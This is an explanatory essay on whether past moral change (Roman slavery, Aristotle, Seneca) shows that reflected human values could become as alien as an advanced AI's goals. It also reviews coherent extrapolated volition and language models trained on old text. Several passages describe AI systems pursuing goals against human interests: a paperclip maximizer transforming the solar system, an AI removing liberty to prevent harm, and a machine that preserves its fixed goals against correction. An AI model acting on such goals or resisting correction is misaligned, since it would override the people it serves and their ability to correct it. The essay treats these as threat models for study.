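# Historical moral change as evidence of how alien reflected values can become

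## The question, the argument and what "alien" can mean

The argument from moral history uses past changes in values to suggest how far human values could change if people kept thinking about them for much longer. People in many societies accepted slavery, the execution of heretics and public torture, which hardly anyone now defends. If thought and argument caused much of that change, then more thought and argument might lead people alive today to values that would now look just as strange to them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) go further and ask whether the odd-looking goals of an advanced AI would be worse than the odd-looking values humans might reach on their own. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have both compared the two.

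In AD 61 a slave murdered his master, Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of the city of Rome. Old custom required the execution of every slave in a murdered master's household, and Pedanius had four hundred. Most of them were plainly innocent, and the people of the city rioted and besieged the Senate house. Kajanto, in *Tacitus on the Slaves*, counts the affair among the most shocking examples of brutality in a slave-owning society. A few senators pleaded for mercy, but the jurist Gaius Cassius argued against them and won. In the speech that the Roman historian Tacitus gives him, Cassius asks whom a large household will save if four hundred slaves could not protect a man of that rank. He also asks what help masters can expect from slaves if even fear for their own lives does not make them give warning.

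Cassius would probably have found it absurd or dangerous to claim that no human being may own another. No senator seems to have gone that far; those who pleaded for the four hundred wanted to spare their lives but would have left them enslaved. Yet some Romans could conceive of the idea. Some three centuries later Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in Asia Minor, preached on a verse of Ecclesiastes whose speaker boasts of his slaves. In the translation on the website Early Church Texts, Gregory asks the slaveholder what he has more of than the person he claims to own, since the two are equals, and accuses him of acquiring people like livestock. Hart (2009), in *The ‘Whole Humanity’*, finds no other surviving ancient text, pagan, Jewish or Christian, that condemns slavery so fiercely. Huffmaster (2019) cautions that Gregory neither calls for the abolition of slavery nor orders his hearers to free their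 slaves at once.

### The argument in five steps

1. Many people in past societies would have found some central moral views of the present alien.
2. Reflection did much of the work of leading from their views to present ones.
3. So reflection can lead to values that those who begin it would find alien.
4. The values that people alive today would hold after much more reflection (their reflected values) may therefore be alien to them.
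5. So the mere fact that an AI's values look alien does not show that they are worse than human reflected values.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about history, and step 3 follows if both are true. Step 4 is an extrapolation, and someone could accept the first three steps and still resist it. Perhaps Roman values were far from where reflection leads and today's values are close, in which case most of the surprising changes have already happened. Step 5 rules out only the inference from "this looks monstrous to me" to "this is worse than anything we would have come to want". Someone who accepts it need not think that an AI's values would be good, or even tolerable.

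### Reflection and basic values

Reflection here means revising one's values by learning facts about the world and oneself, weighing arguments and removing inconsistencies. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two examples. A person who wants revenge on the Capulet family might drop the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. Another person wants to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes the motive is goodness of heart, but would reconsider after seeing a printout of their own emotions that showed a lot of bitterness.

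Plenty of moral change doesn't come from reflection. The Arbital entry imagines people tampering with their own brains and accidentally ending up in permanent bliss, which would change their values without their having reconsidered them. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagines Martians threatening to destroy the planet unless humans largely agree on one form of ethical life. Humans might well agree within a couple of generations, but Williams points out that the threat would explain their agreement, so it would be no sign that they had found a well-grounded way to live. Conquest and propaganda are more ordinary ways to produce such agreement, and step 2 is false to the extent that they caused historical moral change.

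A basic value is something a person values for its own sake. Most moral views instead follow from a value combined with beliefs about the facts. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates the difference with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. Once he learns that it is in box B, he will ask for box B, though what he wants has not changed.

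One can read Cassius's speech in the same way. He wants masters to be safe, he believes that only the terror of collective punishment keeps them safe, and he concludes that four hundred people must die. If someone convinced him that the terror does not work, he might give up the conclusion without changing what he cares about. (The murder itself was some evidence that it does not, since a Senate decree of AD 57 already threatened the whole household with execution.) But his belief about deterrence does not explain why he gives the lives of innocent slaves little weight against the safety of masters. That may rest on a further belief about what slaves are like by nature, the kind of belief Aristotle's defence of slavery relied on, or it may be a basic value. His speech is compatible with either, and what the history can show depends greatly on which is true.

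Yudkowsky's paper also introduced the best-known proposal for using reflected values, coherent extrapolated volition. He suggests that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. "Coherent" restricts this to wishes on which people's extrapolated selves would largely agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might agree, at the limit of extrapolation, that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop people from being turned into paperclips, but not intervene in their choice of toppings.

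Yudkowsky expected some of these wishes to be hard to recognise. He measured the distance between a person and their extrapolated wish by how hard the wish would be to explain to them. At short distance, the person readily agrees once they hear the explanation. At medium distance, the wish seems obvious only after long education and argument. At long distance, they find it "not outrageous or annoying, but blankly incomprehensible". He suggested that distant wishes should count more as warnings than as instructions. For example, there might be an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can follow. That would be a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

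### Four senses of "alien"

The five steps form a coherent argument only if "alien" means the same thing in all of them. The word can mean at least four things, and two cases help to distinguish them: a Roman slaveholder facing abolitionism, and a human facing an AI whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips. This AI, a stock example in writing about AI risk, is far more capable than people.

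One sense of "alien" is **different verdicts**. Someone's values are alien to you in this sense if they approve of something you condemn, or condemn something you approve of. The abolitionist's values are alien to the slaveholder because the abolitionist condemns his household, and the AI's values are alien to us because it approves of a solar system made of paperclips. But neighbours who disagree about the death penalty also have alien values in this sense, so it is a weak one, and a good deal of the argument's plausibility comes from how easily examples satisfy it.

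Values can be alien in the sense that a person cannot see why anyone would hold them. The slaveholder could probably understand objections to slavery better than one might expect. The Roman crowd rioted over the death of innocent slaves, so some people already thought that a slave could suffer an injustice. Gregory's hearers could surely follow him when he said that master and slave were equals, though they may have thought him wrong or carried away. Williams does give a reason to expect some real incomprehension, however. Traditional societies rely heavily on what he called thick ethical concepts, such as "chastity" or "brutal", which both describe and evaluate. Reflection can drive such a concept out of use, and people who no longer use it can no longer form the beliefs it made possible. A person who had lived by the old concepts might then struggle to recognize the thinner talk of "right"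 and "ought" as moral thinking at all. With the paperclip AI, a human could easily follow the planning, since each step is a sensible means to more paperclips, but cannot find anything that would make paperclips worth wanting for their own sake.

**No route from one's own commitments.** Williams's account of reasons for action makes this sense more exact. *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (Fricker, 2010) explains that, on this account, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motivations they already have, or would have without their errors of fact and reasoning. Fricker uses Williams's example of a man who treats his wife badly. If sound deliberation could not lead him from anything he cares about to treating her better, he has no reason to do so, though others may still call him heartless. Values are alien to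 a person in this sense when sound deliberation could not lead from the person's own motivations to those values.

Nobody knows whether sound argument could have led Cassius from his own values to abolition. Gregory, also a Roman, got most of the way there, but he started from Christian premises that Cassius lacked. Hart points out that Gregory's sermon stands alone in the surviving literature, which suggests that few others came as close. It seems clearer that sound argument would not lead people to the paperclip goal. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of paperclips or solar systems, and remarks that Fred would still not want anyone to build an AI that tiled the solar system with paperclips. More knowledge would only help Fred understand what he was objecting to. Some sound argument could conceivably lead to the paperclip goal, but no one has produced even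 the first step of one.

**Worthless results at full power.** The last sense concerns the world that something very powerful would produce if it acted on the values without restraint. In Yudkowsky's rough model, everything a person cares about is a sum, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), where x is a possible future and each U stands for one of the many drives in human psychology. (He grants that human minds do not really work this way.) An AI built with approximate copies of only the first ten would push the future toward whatever scores best on those ten and ignore the other 235. It might, for instance, keep people from all harm by taking away their liberty. The paperclip AI has none of the 245, so its future would contain almost nothing that people care about.

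Abolition did not do this to what slaveholders valued. A Roman slaveholder who woke up in a society without slaves would have lost wealth, rank and service, and might have been furious. He would still have found families, friendship, wine, lawsuits and poetry. In this sense, abolitionist values would not have been alien to him.

The argument is weakest here. The historical cases are clear examples of different verdicts, doubtful examples of unintelligible reasons or missing routes, and poor examples of worthless results. Worthless results are what most worry people about a powerful AI. If steps 1 to 4 establish only that reflected values may lead to surprising verdicts, then step 5 is true of an AI whose verdicts are surprising, but gives no support to one that would leave no people, friendship or pleasure behind. One reply is that no past society acted on its values with anything like full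 power, so history could hardly contain an example of worthless results even if some of those values would have produced them. The same is true of the reflected values of people alive today. This reply only leaves the question open, so it does not give the argument the support it needs.

### Horror at first sight and rejection after reflection

Whichever sense of "alien" is meant, a person's first reaction to some values is distinct from their judgement after reflection. Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine America in 1800 seeing America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone. Others would be appalled that federal law had forced a few people's opinion about slavery on every state. Most abolitionists, he thinks, would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He calls the characters in 1950s films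 "aliens from the past", and he thinks something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify people now, precisely because it would be better. He offers this as speculation about how the dead would react, but the distinction it depends on is sound, because people can be horrified by a view that they would come to hold.

Arbital sharpens the difficulty with an example in which ancient Greeks program a superintelligence. If they wrote in their own values directly, the entry supposes, they would ask for glorious deaths in battle. Suppose they instead tell the machine to work out what they would want after reflection. If they peek at the answer and find no glorious deaths in it, they are horrified. But if they don't peek, the machine might have a flaw they did not foresee and turn their world into paperclips, which would also have horrified them had they looked. Their horror would be the same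 kind of evidence in both cases, but it would mislead them in the first, where the machine had correctly worked out what they would want.

That is the best case for step 5. Initial revulsion is a poor way to tell one's own reflected values from a machine's malfunction, but another test may work better. The Greeks could ask whether they would still reject the result after hearing the arguments for it. By hypothesis they would come to accept a world without glorious deaths, but nothing suggests that they would come to accept paperclips. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", one tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge's success would depend on whether they could distinguish shock from considered rejection.

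### Williams and the relativism of distance

Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to pass judgement across such distances. Williams distinguished real from notional confrontations between outlooks. A confrontation is real for a group if each outlook is a real option for them, meaning that they already hold it or could adopt it, live by it in their actual circumstances and keep their hold on reality. It is notional if they know of both outlooks but at least one is not a real option for them. Enthusiasts can imitate a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, for example, but nobody today can live as one. Williams also thought that an option could exist in only one direction, since members of surviving traditional societies could take up some version of modern life but modern people could not take up theirs.

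Williams then proposed what he called the relativism of distance. Words such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" apply to an outlook of this large-scale kind only in real confrontations, and people should not make such judgements in notional ones. This differs from the familiar doctrine that slavery was right for the Romans, which is itself a judgement on them. His reason, in an earlier essay that Fricker quotes, was that appraisal at such a distance lacks "the relation to our concerns which alone gives any point or substance to appraisal". Callcut, in *Wrestling with relativism*, reports his view that people may comment on the past but are not obliged to, and his joke about picturing oneself as Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of the injustices. Williams thought that scientific theories, by contrast, could be judged even in notional confrontations. No chemist could now live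 as a believer in phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once supposed to give off, but everyone may say that the theory is false.

Williams allowed one possible exception to the relativism of distance: social justice, which includes the question of slavery. Past societies had their own conceptions of justice, and some modern conceptions apply the same ideas more radically, so the two are still in something like real confrontation. One can also call a whole society unjust without deciding whether anyone was to blame. Williams doubted that people in past hierarchies had an alternative open to them. On his account, modern people see them as mistaken in believing the myths that made the hierarchy look necessary on religious or metaphysical grounds.

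Fricker thinks the main distinction fails, because she sees no reason why it should be improper to judge an outlook that nobody could convert to. The test would also rule out too many judgments. A group of people today could not sincerely live as the Victorians did, denying women the vote and being shocked by bare ankles, yet Williams never meant to put the Victorians beyond criticism. She also finds the exception for justice ad hoc, since other moral concepts have ancestors too. She defends a narrower claim instead, that blame is out of place when a person's position in history left them unable to form the moral thought they needed. This seems more useful for Rome. It may well excuse Cassius on the question of owning people at all, but he has less excuse on killing four hundred for the act of one, because fellow senators were arguing for mercy in front of him.

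Williams also applied his relativism to the future, which bears on step 4. People in remote generations are in purely notional confrontation with people today, but people today have some responsibility for what those generations will value. He concluded that nobody should try to fix the values of future society, and that the right legacy is free inquiry and the habit of reflection. A reader who agrees will be less troubled by the thought that reflected values might look alien, but this reassurance does not extend to AI. Heysse (2010), in *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*, explains that for Williams a confrontation with a present-day culture is never merely notional, even when one could not convert to it, because both sides have to live on the same planet. A powerful AI with plans for the planet would be in the same position, so Williams's relativism would give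 people no reason to refrain from judging its values by their own.

### What would make the history evidence

That moral views have changed enormously is not in dispute, and taken alone it supports the argument very little. The question is what explains the change. On one hypothesis, R, reflection moves basic values a long way. On a rival, C, basic values stayed roughly where they were, and changes in circumstances or in factual beliefs did the work. A piece of history, E, favours R only if it is likelier on R than on C. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem,

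P(R | E) / P(C | E) = [P(R) / P(C)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | C)].

Most people once accepted slavery and most now reject it, but both hypotheses lead us to expect something like this. If this fact had a probability of 0.9 on R and 0.8 on C, a person who started at even odds should move to only about 53 percent for R. We would learn more from good evidence that many slaveholders gave up slavery after hearing arguments against it, even though this left them worse off and they had no new factual beliefs and no change in their circumstances. If that evidence had a probability of 0.6 on R and 0.1 on C, the same person, again starting at even odds, should move to about 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but any historical evidence must be much more probable on one hypothesis than on the other to favor it strongly.

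Reflection, as defined here, includes learning facts, so it can change people's moral verdicts without changing their basic values. Suppose Romans accepted slavery only because they had false beliefs about slaves, and better information later ended it. Step 2 would be true, because reflection would have caused the change. But the slaveholder would be in the same position as Fred with the boxes. He would have wanted the same things all along, and only the verdict of abolitionism would have been alien to him. A good teacher could have brought him to accept it by correcting his beliefs. The case would therefore not show that reflection can lead people to basic values they could not recognise.

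Williams's remark about myths points toward C, since a hierarchy that rests on a myth can lose its defenders when people stop believing the myth. He also took from critical theory, a tradition of social criticism, the question of whether people accepted a hierarchy's justification only because the hierarchy had the power to make them accept it. If they did, their acceptance was never a considered value, and its disappearance is weak evidence about what reflection does to considered values.

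## Consulting the past in imagination and with language models

Nobody can ask an ancient Roman or Greek what they think of present morality, so step 1 of the argument, that many of them would have found it alien, needs indirect evidence. Some writers have imagined the conversation. More recently, researchers have used language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of writing how to continue a text. They train the models on old documents and then ask them moral questions.

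### The chronophone

In *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines that Archimedes, the mathematician of ancient Syracuse, has invented a telephone that reaches the twenty-first century. You can give him advice, and you might hope to spare the world many centuries of slavery. But the device transmits the way of thinking that produced your words, not the words themselves, so Archimedes hears whatever that way of thinking would produce in his own time.

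Suppose you tell Archimedes that women should have the vote. You got this advice by recalling what your society considers wise government. The same procedure in Syracuse gives a different answer, so Archimedes hears that he should install a virtuous tyrant such as Hiero II, who gave the city fifty years of peace. Next you build a careful argument in the manner of Plato, from premises that an impartial listener would grant, to the conclusion that all sentient beings should be equal before the law. Archimedes hears an equally careful argument for giving special privileges to wealthy male landowners. You had picked your conclusion first and then looked for premises, and anyone who did that in Syracuse would end up defending the values of that society.

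Telling Archimedes the truth doesn't help either if you say "The Earth circles the Sun," because you are repeating what your culture believes, and he hears that the Sun circles the Earth. You also can't lead him to the scientific method through hints, because you already know the conclusion, which the people who first developed the method did not.

You can transmit real doubt. If you have seriously wondered whether your own culture's methods of inquiry are sound, Archimedes hears doubts about deference to authority that are as deep or as shallow as yours. He hears something non-obvious only if you say something that isn't obvious today. Hanson suggested in the comments that he would encourage Archimedes to make useful devices that earn money. Yudkowsky replied that educated people today already believe in this, so Archimedes might hear praise for conquering enemy territory.

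The lesson bears on step 2, the claim that reflection caused much of the moral change. At some point somebody went from accepting slavery to rejecting it. That person cannot have changed their mind by looking for arguments against slavery, because anyone who looks for them has already turned against it.

This is right about the first convert, but it covers less of the history than it seems to. Once a few people oppose slavery, they can deliberately search for persuasive arguments, which may convert many others who would never have thought of them. Enslaved people had reason to object to their own enslavement from the start, without any change of mind, though that is not yet an objection to slavery in general. One reader complained that the device fails even as fiction, since no unique rule matches a modern justification with an ancient one. That is fair, and the messages Archimedes receives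 are Yudkowsky's guesses, but the point about arguing toward a known conclusion does not depend on them. The story gives no evidence on step 1, because Yudkowsky leaves open whether you could persuade Archimedes if you spoke to him directly.

### An AI with the moral code of ancient Greece

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine Archimedes building a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed version of Greek morality. They give a reason to expect such a code to stay fixed even in a machine that could rewrite itself. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because when he made the choice he did not want anyone killed. Similarly, a machine whose goals included upholding slavery would tend to preserve those goals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think building such a mind could have been a very great tragedy, and that people today are in much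 the same position. For example, future people may regard compulsory schooling, or letting children leave school at eighteen, as child abuse.

Making the machine's values change at random would not have helped the Greeks, since most random changes to a moral code are foolish or meaningless. We also would not have wanted Archimedes to build an enhanced version of whatever his own civilization admired. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how a machine built by someone with no more moral expertise than Archimedes could recognize at least some present morality as progress rather than instability. They compare the problem with chess. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not have supplied its best moves, but they could define winning, and nobody has a comparable definition for ethics.

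Coherent extrapolated volition would replace the missing definition with what people would want after reflection. People disagree about where reflection would have led the ancient Greeks, and so about whether this would have kept Archimedes's machine from locking in their values. On one view, those values were not stable under reflection, and locking them in would be like holding a five-year-old to their choice of career. If so, extrapolating from the ancient Greeks would give roughly the same result as extrapolating from people alive today.

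Opponents reply that historical change differs from a person thinking things through, since conquest, for example, can change a people's values without any reflection. They expect different periods and cultures to end up with very different values. They also suspect that any procedure that always arrives at modern liberal values has those values built into it.

Part of this dispute is about the extrapolation procedure, and two people can disagree about the Greeks because they have different procedures in mind. A procedure that starts only from the mental traits all humans share will give Archimedes and a modern reader the same result, because their inputs are the same. One that starts from everything a particular person cares about will probably give them different results.

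Even if the procedure were settled, intuition could not decide the matter. A reader who imagines Archimedes thinking about slavery has to supply his thoughts, and will naturally supply ones that seem good to someone who already rejects slavery. The imagined Archimedes then comes to reject slavery whether or not the real one would have, so the exercise is hardly evidence either way. A sceptic who imagines a stubborn Archimedes has the same problem. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants has discussed whether Aristotle could have seen that slavery is wrong. The answer depends on facts about Aristotle and his society that nobody can find by introspection.

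### ProgressGym and its eighteen models

With a language model, the researcher at least does not make up the answers. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, gathered 38 gigabytes of mostly English text dating from 1221 to 2022, including books, letters and legal documents, and divided it by century. For each of the nine centuries they gave further training to two sizes of Llama 3, a modern model from the company Meta, which produced eighteen historical models. They then put thousands of multiple-choice questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews to the models and reduced each one's answers to a list of 19 numbers. One number stands for loyalty to the group, another for not deceiving people, and so on. The similarity of two models with lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between the lists,

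cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two have the same proportions.

The purpose was practical. Qiu and colleagues worry that AI systems trained on present opinion will help to freeze it, and they wanted to find out whether training methods could take moral change into account. They set three tasks, each of which moves through the centuries in order while an AI learns from the preferences of the historical models:

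- **Following.** The AI should stay close to the values of the current century's model. A perfect score is 8.
- **Predicting.** The AI should come close to the values of later centuries, and the scoring rewards resemblance to the more distant ones. A perfect score is 45.
- **Co-evolving.** Influence runs both ways. The simulated human population, itself a language model, trains on the AI's answers as well as on those of the next century's model. It scores well, again out of 45, if its values keep up with the real sequence or run ahead of it.

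The simplest method retrained the AI on current preferences at every step, without forecasting. Other methods extended past trends, either in a straight line one century ahead or along a curve two centuries ahead. With direct preference optimization, a common way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the simplest method scored highest on following, with 7.03, and on predicting, with 31.7 against 31.3 for the straight line and 30.1 for the curve. The curve scored highest on co-evolving, with 39.0 against 36.7 for simple retraining. With an older training method, the curve scored highest on both following and predicting. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to its stability, since some of the other combinations badly damaged the AI's ability to follow instructions. They call the results exploratory, and none of the forecasting methods amounted to a dependable law of moral change.

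All of this is evidence about moral history only if the eighteen models reflect the values of their centuries, which is doubtful. The models' worldviews differed more the further apart their centuries were, with some exceptions. But on basic moral concerns such as fairness and avoiding harm, the thirteenth-century model closely resembled the twenty-first-century one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been fairly stable, which would favour hypothesis C of the previous section, that basic values stayed roughly where they were. But the result would be the same if the extra training had barely changed the underlying modern model, and they concede that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. They also used another modern model to clean the old texts and translate them into modern English. When they asked the larger thirteenth-century model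 about the relation between God and the king, its answer mentioned what people often believe "in many monarchies", a phrase that a subject of Henry III would be unlikely to use.

Other projects have met the same difficulty. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models imitated old prose well enough to pass an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the imitations from authentic text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, explain that a model trained on modern text retains knowledge of what came later, much as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the Second World War. Instructing the model to ignore later events does not fully remove this knowledge. They recommend training a model from scratch only on text written up to a chosen date, and have trained a family of models, Ranke-4B, this way.

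### Models trained only on old text

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents another such model, TypewriterLM, with a cut-off in 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a larger one, talkie, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

The most direct comparison on moral questions uses talkie. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) rewrote twelve questions from old opinion surveys as unfinished sentences with no moral words. A 1936 question about married women's work became a sentence about a wife who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household. They had talkie complete each sentence repeatedly and compared the majority verdict with that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI. The majority verdicts were opposite on ten of the twelve items, which included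 contraception, abortion, premarital and same-sex relations, and women in high office. In talkie's completions, hitting a misbehaving child was justifiable because it prevents worse behaviour, and marriage between people of different races was unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

Ten out of twelve is not an estimate of how far morality as a whole has moved, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics, some of them from the questions on which American opinion had shifted most. In 94 of 300 early trials, GPT-5.5 also commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers restricted it to two options, which may have sharpened the contrast.

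In a cruder example from a Polish project, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two small models trained on text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a hostile newspaper column. The smaller model produced the stock Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one invented population statistics that contradicted each other within three lines. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. The sources plainly contained the prejudice, but a prompt that names the topic cannot show how common it was.

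These results support step 1 if "alien" means only reaching different verdicts, which is its weakest sense. They give some evidence against a stronger sense, in which one side cannot see why anyone would hold the other's view. Yakura and colleagues asked 240 people in Britain and the United States to predict a model's verdicts and reasons. Each person had up to three attempts per question, with feedback after each. On a scale where 3 meant the right side with a wrong or missing reason and 5 meant the right side with substantially the right reason, people's best attempts averaged 4.27 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. So present-day people could follow the reasoning of the 1930 texts almost as well as that of a modern model. But step 1 is about whether people in the past could understand the present, and 1930 is fairly recent. Rome would be a harder test, but its surviving literature is far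 too small to train a model like talkie.

Some participants also found statements in talkie's output that endorsed equality in the abstract and others that denied it to particular groups. If many writers of the period held both views, resolving the inconsistency might have led them toward present-day views, but they could also have resolved it by giving up the general principle.

### Whose opinions, and from when

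Yakura and colleagues stress that a historical model extrapolates from what people wrote and archives preserved, and that the poor did little of the writing. Göttlich and colleagues add that digitization and the dominance of a few languages narrow the record further. In step 1, a model trained on this record will probably make equality seem stranger than it would have seemed to the population as a whole, because people who benefited from a hierarchy wrote more than those at the bottom of it. We know about the crowd that rioted over Pedanius's slaves only because members of the elite recorded it.

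Early Gallup surveys offer a partial check on Talkie's verdicts, which matched majority opinion on five of eight items, or five of seven excluding abortion, where the wording differed too much to compare. But the surveys date from the mid-1930s to the 1960s, so a mismatch could mean that the texts were unrepresentative or that opinion had changed.

Later material can also get into the training data through misdated documents or a modern editor's introduction to an old book. Levine and colleagues filtered for this, yet an earlier version of talkie could list New Deal laws, and some information about the Second World War and the United Nations remains in the present one. They also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers when they trained it for conversation, which they accept made its behaviour less true to the period. TypewriterLM avoided this problem because its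 example answers came directly from historical documents. Its developers also measured the probability that it and similar models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after the cut-off, while a modern model's results stayed comparatively flat. This is good evidence that few later facts got in. Later attitudes would be harder to detect, because a modern editor can express disapproval of slavery without mentioning any event or date.

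The most serious limit for the argument as a whole is that these models reproduce opinions people stated, while steps 2 and 3 concern what people would conclude on reflection. One could give talkie an argument for racial equality and see whether its verdict changed, but the result would be hard to interpret, because the wording might be responsible for any change. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' moral ratings matched people's on 30 scenarios, but diverged after small changes of wording that altered the meaning. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, but the models rated the two about equally. Newer models may do better, but talkie is weaker than a modern model of the same design trained with the same computing power.

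Yakura and colleagues propose a better test, which nobody seems to have run on a moral question. Researchers would train a historical model further on one person's writings up to some date and withhold the later writings to check its predictions. The best subject here would be someone who defended slavery when young and opposed it later. Even if the model correctly predicted this change of mind when given the arguments that person later encountered, friends, career and age might have caused the change as much as the arguments did.

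## What past thinkers wrote about slavery and punishment

Old texts are a more direct test of step 1 than imagined or simulated conversations. If past writers argued against something like the present view, they could understand it, and it was alien to them mainly in that they disagreed with it. If they could make no sense of it, or nobody ever raised it, the gap was wider. Slavery and cruel punishment are good test cases because some very able people defended them in writing and gave their reasons.

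### Aristotle on natural slavery

Aristotle, in *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, begins his discussion of slavery with a dispute. Some people, he reports, hold that a master's rule over slaves is contrary to nature. They say that only law makes one person a slave and another free, and that slavery is therefore unjust. Aristotle doesn't name them. One candidate is Alcidamas, a rhetorician of the previous generation, whom an ancient commentator credits with the saying that God left everyone free and nature made nobody a slave. So some Greeks already held that slavery was unjust, and Aristotle set out to answer them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

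1. A household needs tools, and some tools are alive. A slave is a living possession that serves the master's life, as a bed or a garment does, and belongs to the master wholly.
2. Wherever parts make up a whole, one part rules and another obeys, and both do better when the superior part rules. The soul rules the body in this way, and people rule tame animals.
3. Some human beings are as inferior to others as the body is to the soul. Bodily labour is the best they can do. They can follow reasoning but have none of their own.
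4. So such people are better off under a master, and slavery is right for them.

The third premise is the factual one, and Aristotle later puts it more strongly, writing that the slave "has no deliberative faculty at all". The evaluative premise is harder to find because he never states it separately. He thinks children also deliberate poorly, because their faculty is immature, but he wants fathers to rule them with affection and does not conclude that anyone may use them as tools. A lack of judgement shows at most that a person needs guidance. To justify ownership, Aristotle needs the further claim that someone who permanently lacks the power to deliberate may serve as an instrument of another person's life.

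Aristotle's own concessions suggest that he would have changed his conclusion if he had come to believe that all adults can deliberate. He grants that his opponents are partly right, because many people became slaves through capture in war, and the war may have been unjust. Where slavery rests only on law and force, he says, master and slave have no common interest. He also admits that nature often gives a slave the body of a free man, and that nobody can see the beauty of a soul. If all adults can deliberate, his argument leaves no natural slaves, and every slave in Greece was enslaved only by law and force.

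It is less clear that anyone could have convinced Aristotle, because his belief in natural slavery survived so much contrary evidence that it probably had some other support. He mentions that masters who can afford it leave their households to stewards, who in Greece were often slaves themselves. He wants masters to reason with slaves as well as command them. Elsewhere in the *Politics* he recommends offering all slaves freedom as a reward, although he claims that natural slaves are better off enslaved. An ancient biographer preserves a will in which he freed several of his own slaves.

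The need for labour may have helped sustain Greek slavery. Aristotle remarks that if shuttles wove cloth and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, masters would not need slaves. Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* that most Greeks regarded slavery as necessary and so hardly asked whether it was just. Aristotle was unusual in trying to show that it was. If Williams is right, slavery depended on a belief that its labour was needed as well as on a belief about slaves, and a Greek who gave up the belief about slaves might have looked for another defence.

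Even with both beliefs corrected, Aristotle's principle would still seem to allow people to own those who cannot deliberate for themselves and put them to work. Some people really are in that position, for example after a severe brain injury, but hardly anyone today thinks that others may therefore enslave them. Better information alone could have changed his verdict on the slaves of Athens, as we would expect under hypothesis C, but the principle looks more like a basic value, which information about slaves would not have changed.

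### Seneca's letter on master and slave

False beliefs about slaves were not all that kept ancient thinkers from abolitionism, because the Roman philosopher Seneca lacked those beliefs and still was not an abolitionist. He was one of the richest men in Rome and still an adviser to the emperor Nero in AD 61, when the Senate debated the fate of Pedanius's four hundred slaves. In *On Master and Slave*, a letter to his friend Lucilius from the next few years, Seneca writes that slaves are human beings, comrades and unpretentious friends. He says that the slave comes from the same stock as the master, and breathes, lives and dies on equal terms with him.

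Seneca describes dinners of the rich at which slaves stand hungry all night and masters have them whipped for a cough or a sneeze. A grown man who serves the wine must dress as a woman and have his beard plucked out so that he still looks like a boy. Seneca also takes up a proverb that a man has as many enemies as he has slaves. He answers that slaves become enemies because of how their masters treat them. This is close to a direct reply to Cassius, who had taken the hostility of slaves for granted and wanted to contain it with terror.

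Seneca did not think that slaves deserved their position. He reminds Lucilius that well-born young officers had ended up as shepherds after one of Rome's civil wars, and that Plato had been a captive. He tells of Callistus, whose master put him up for sale with a batch of worthless slaves and later stood in line outside Callistus's door but was not let in. Seneca advises Lucilius to treat his inferiors as he would want his superiors to treat him.

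Seneca expects readers to accuse him of offering slaves the liberty cap, the felt cap that freed slaves wore, and of toppling masters from their place. So at least some Romans could imagine a general freeing of slaves, if only as an accusation. Seneca replies that he wants slaves to respect their masters rather than fear them, but he does not argue that slaves ought to be free. He says masters should punish with words rather than the whip, and should invite to dinner those slaves whose character deserves it. *The Perversion of Nature in the Slavery of Seneca's 47th Letter* finds two kinds of slavery in the letter, an older household slavery softened by friendship and a decadent urban kind full of enmity. Seneca condemns the second, but he regards slavery itself as part of human life and of Roman society.

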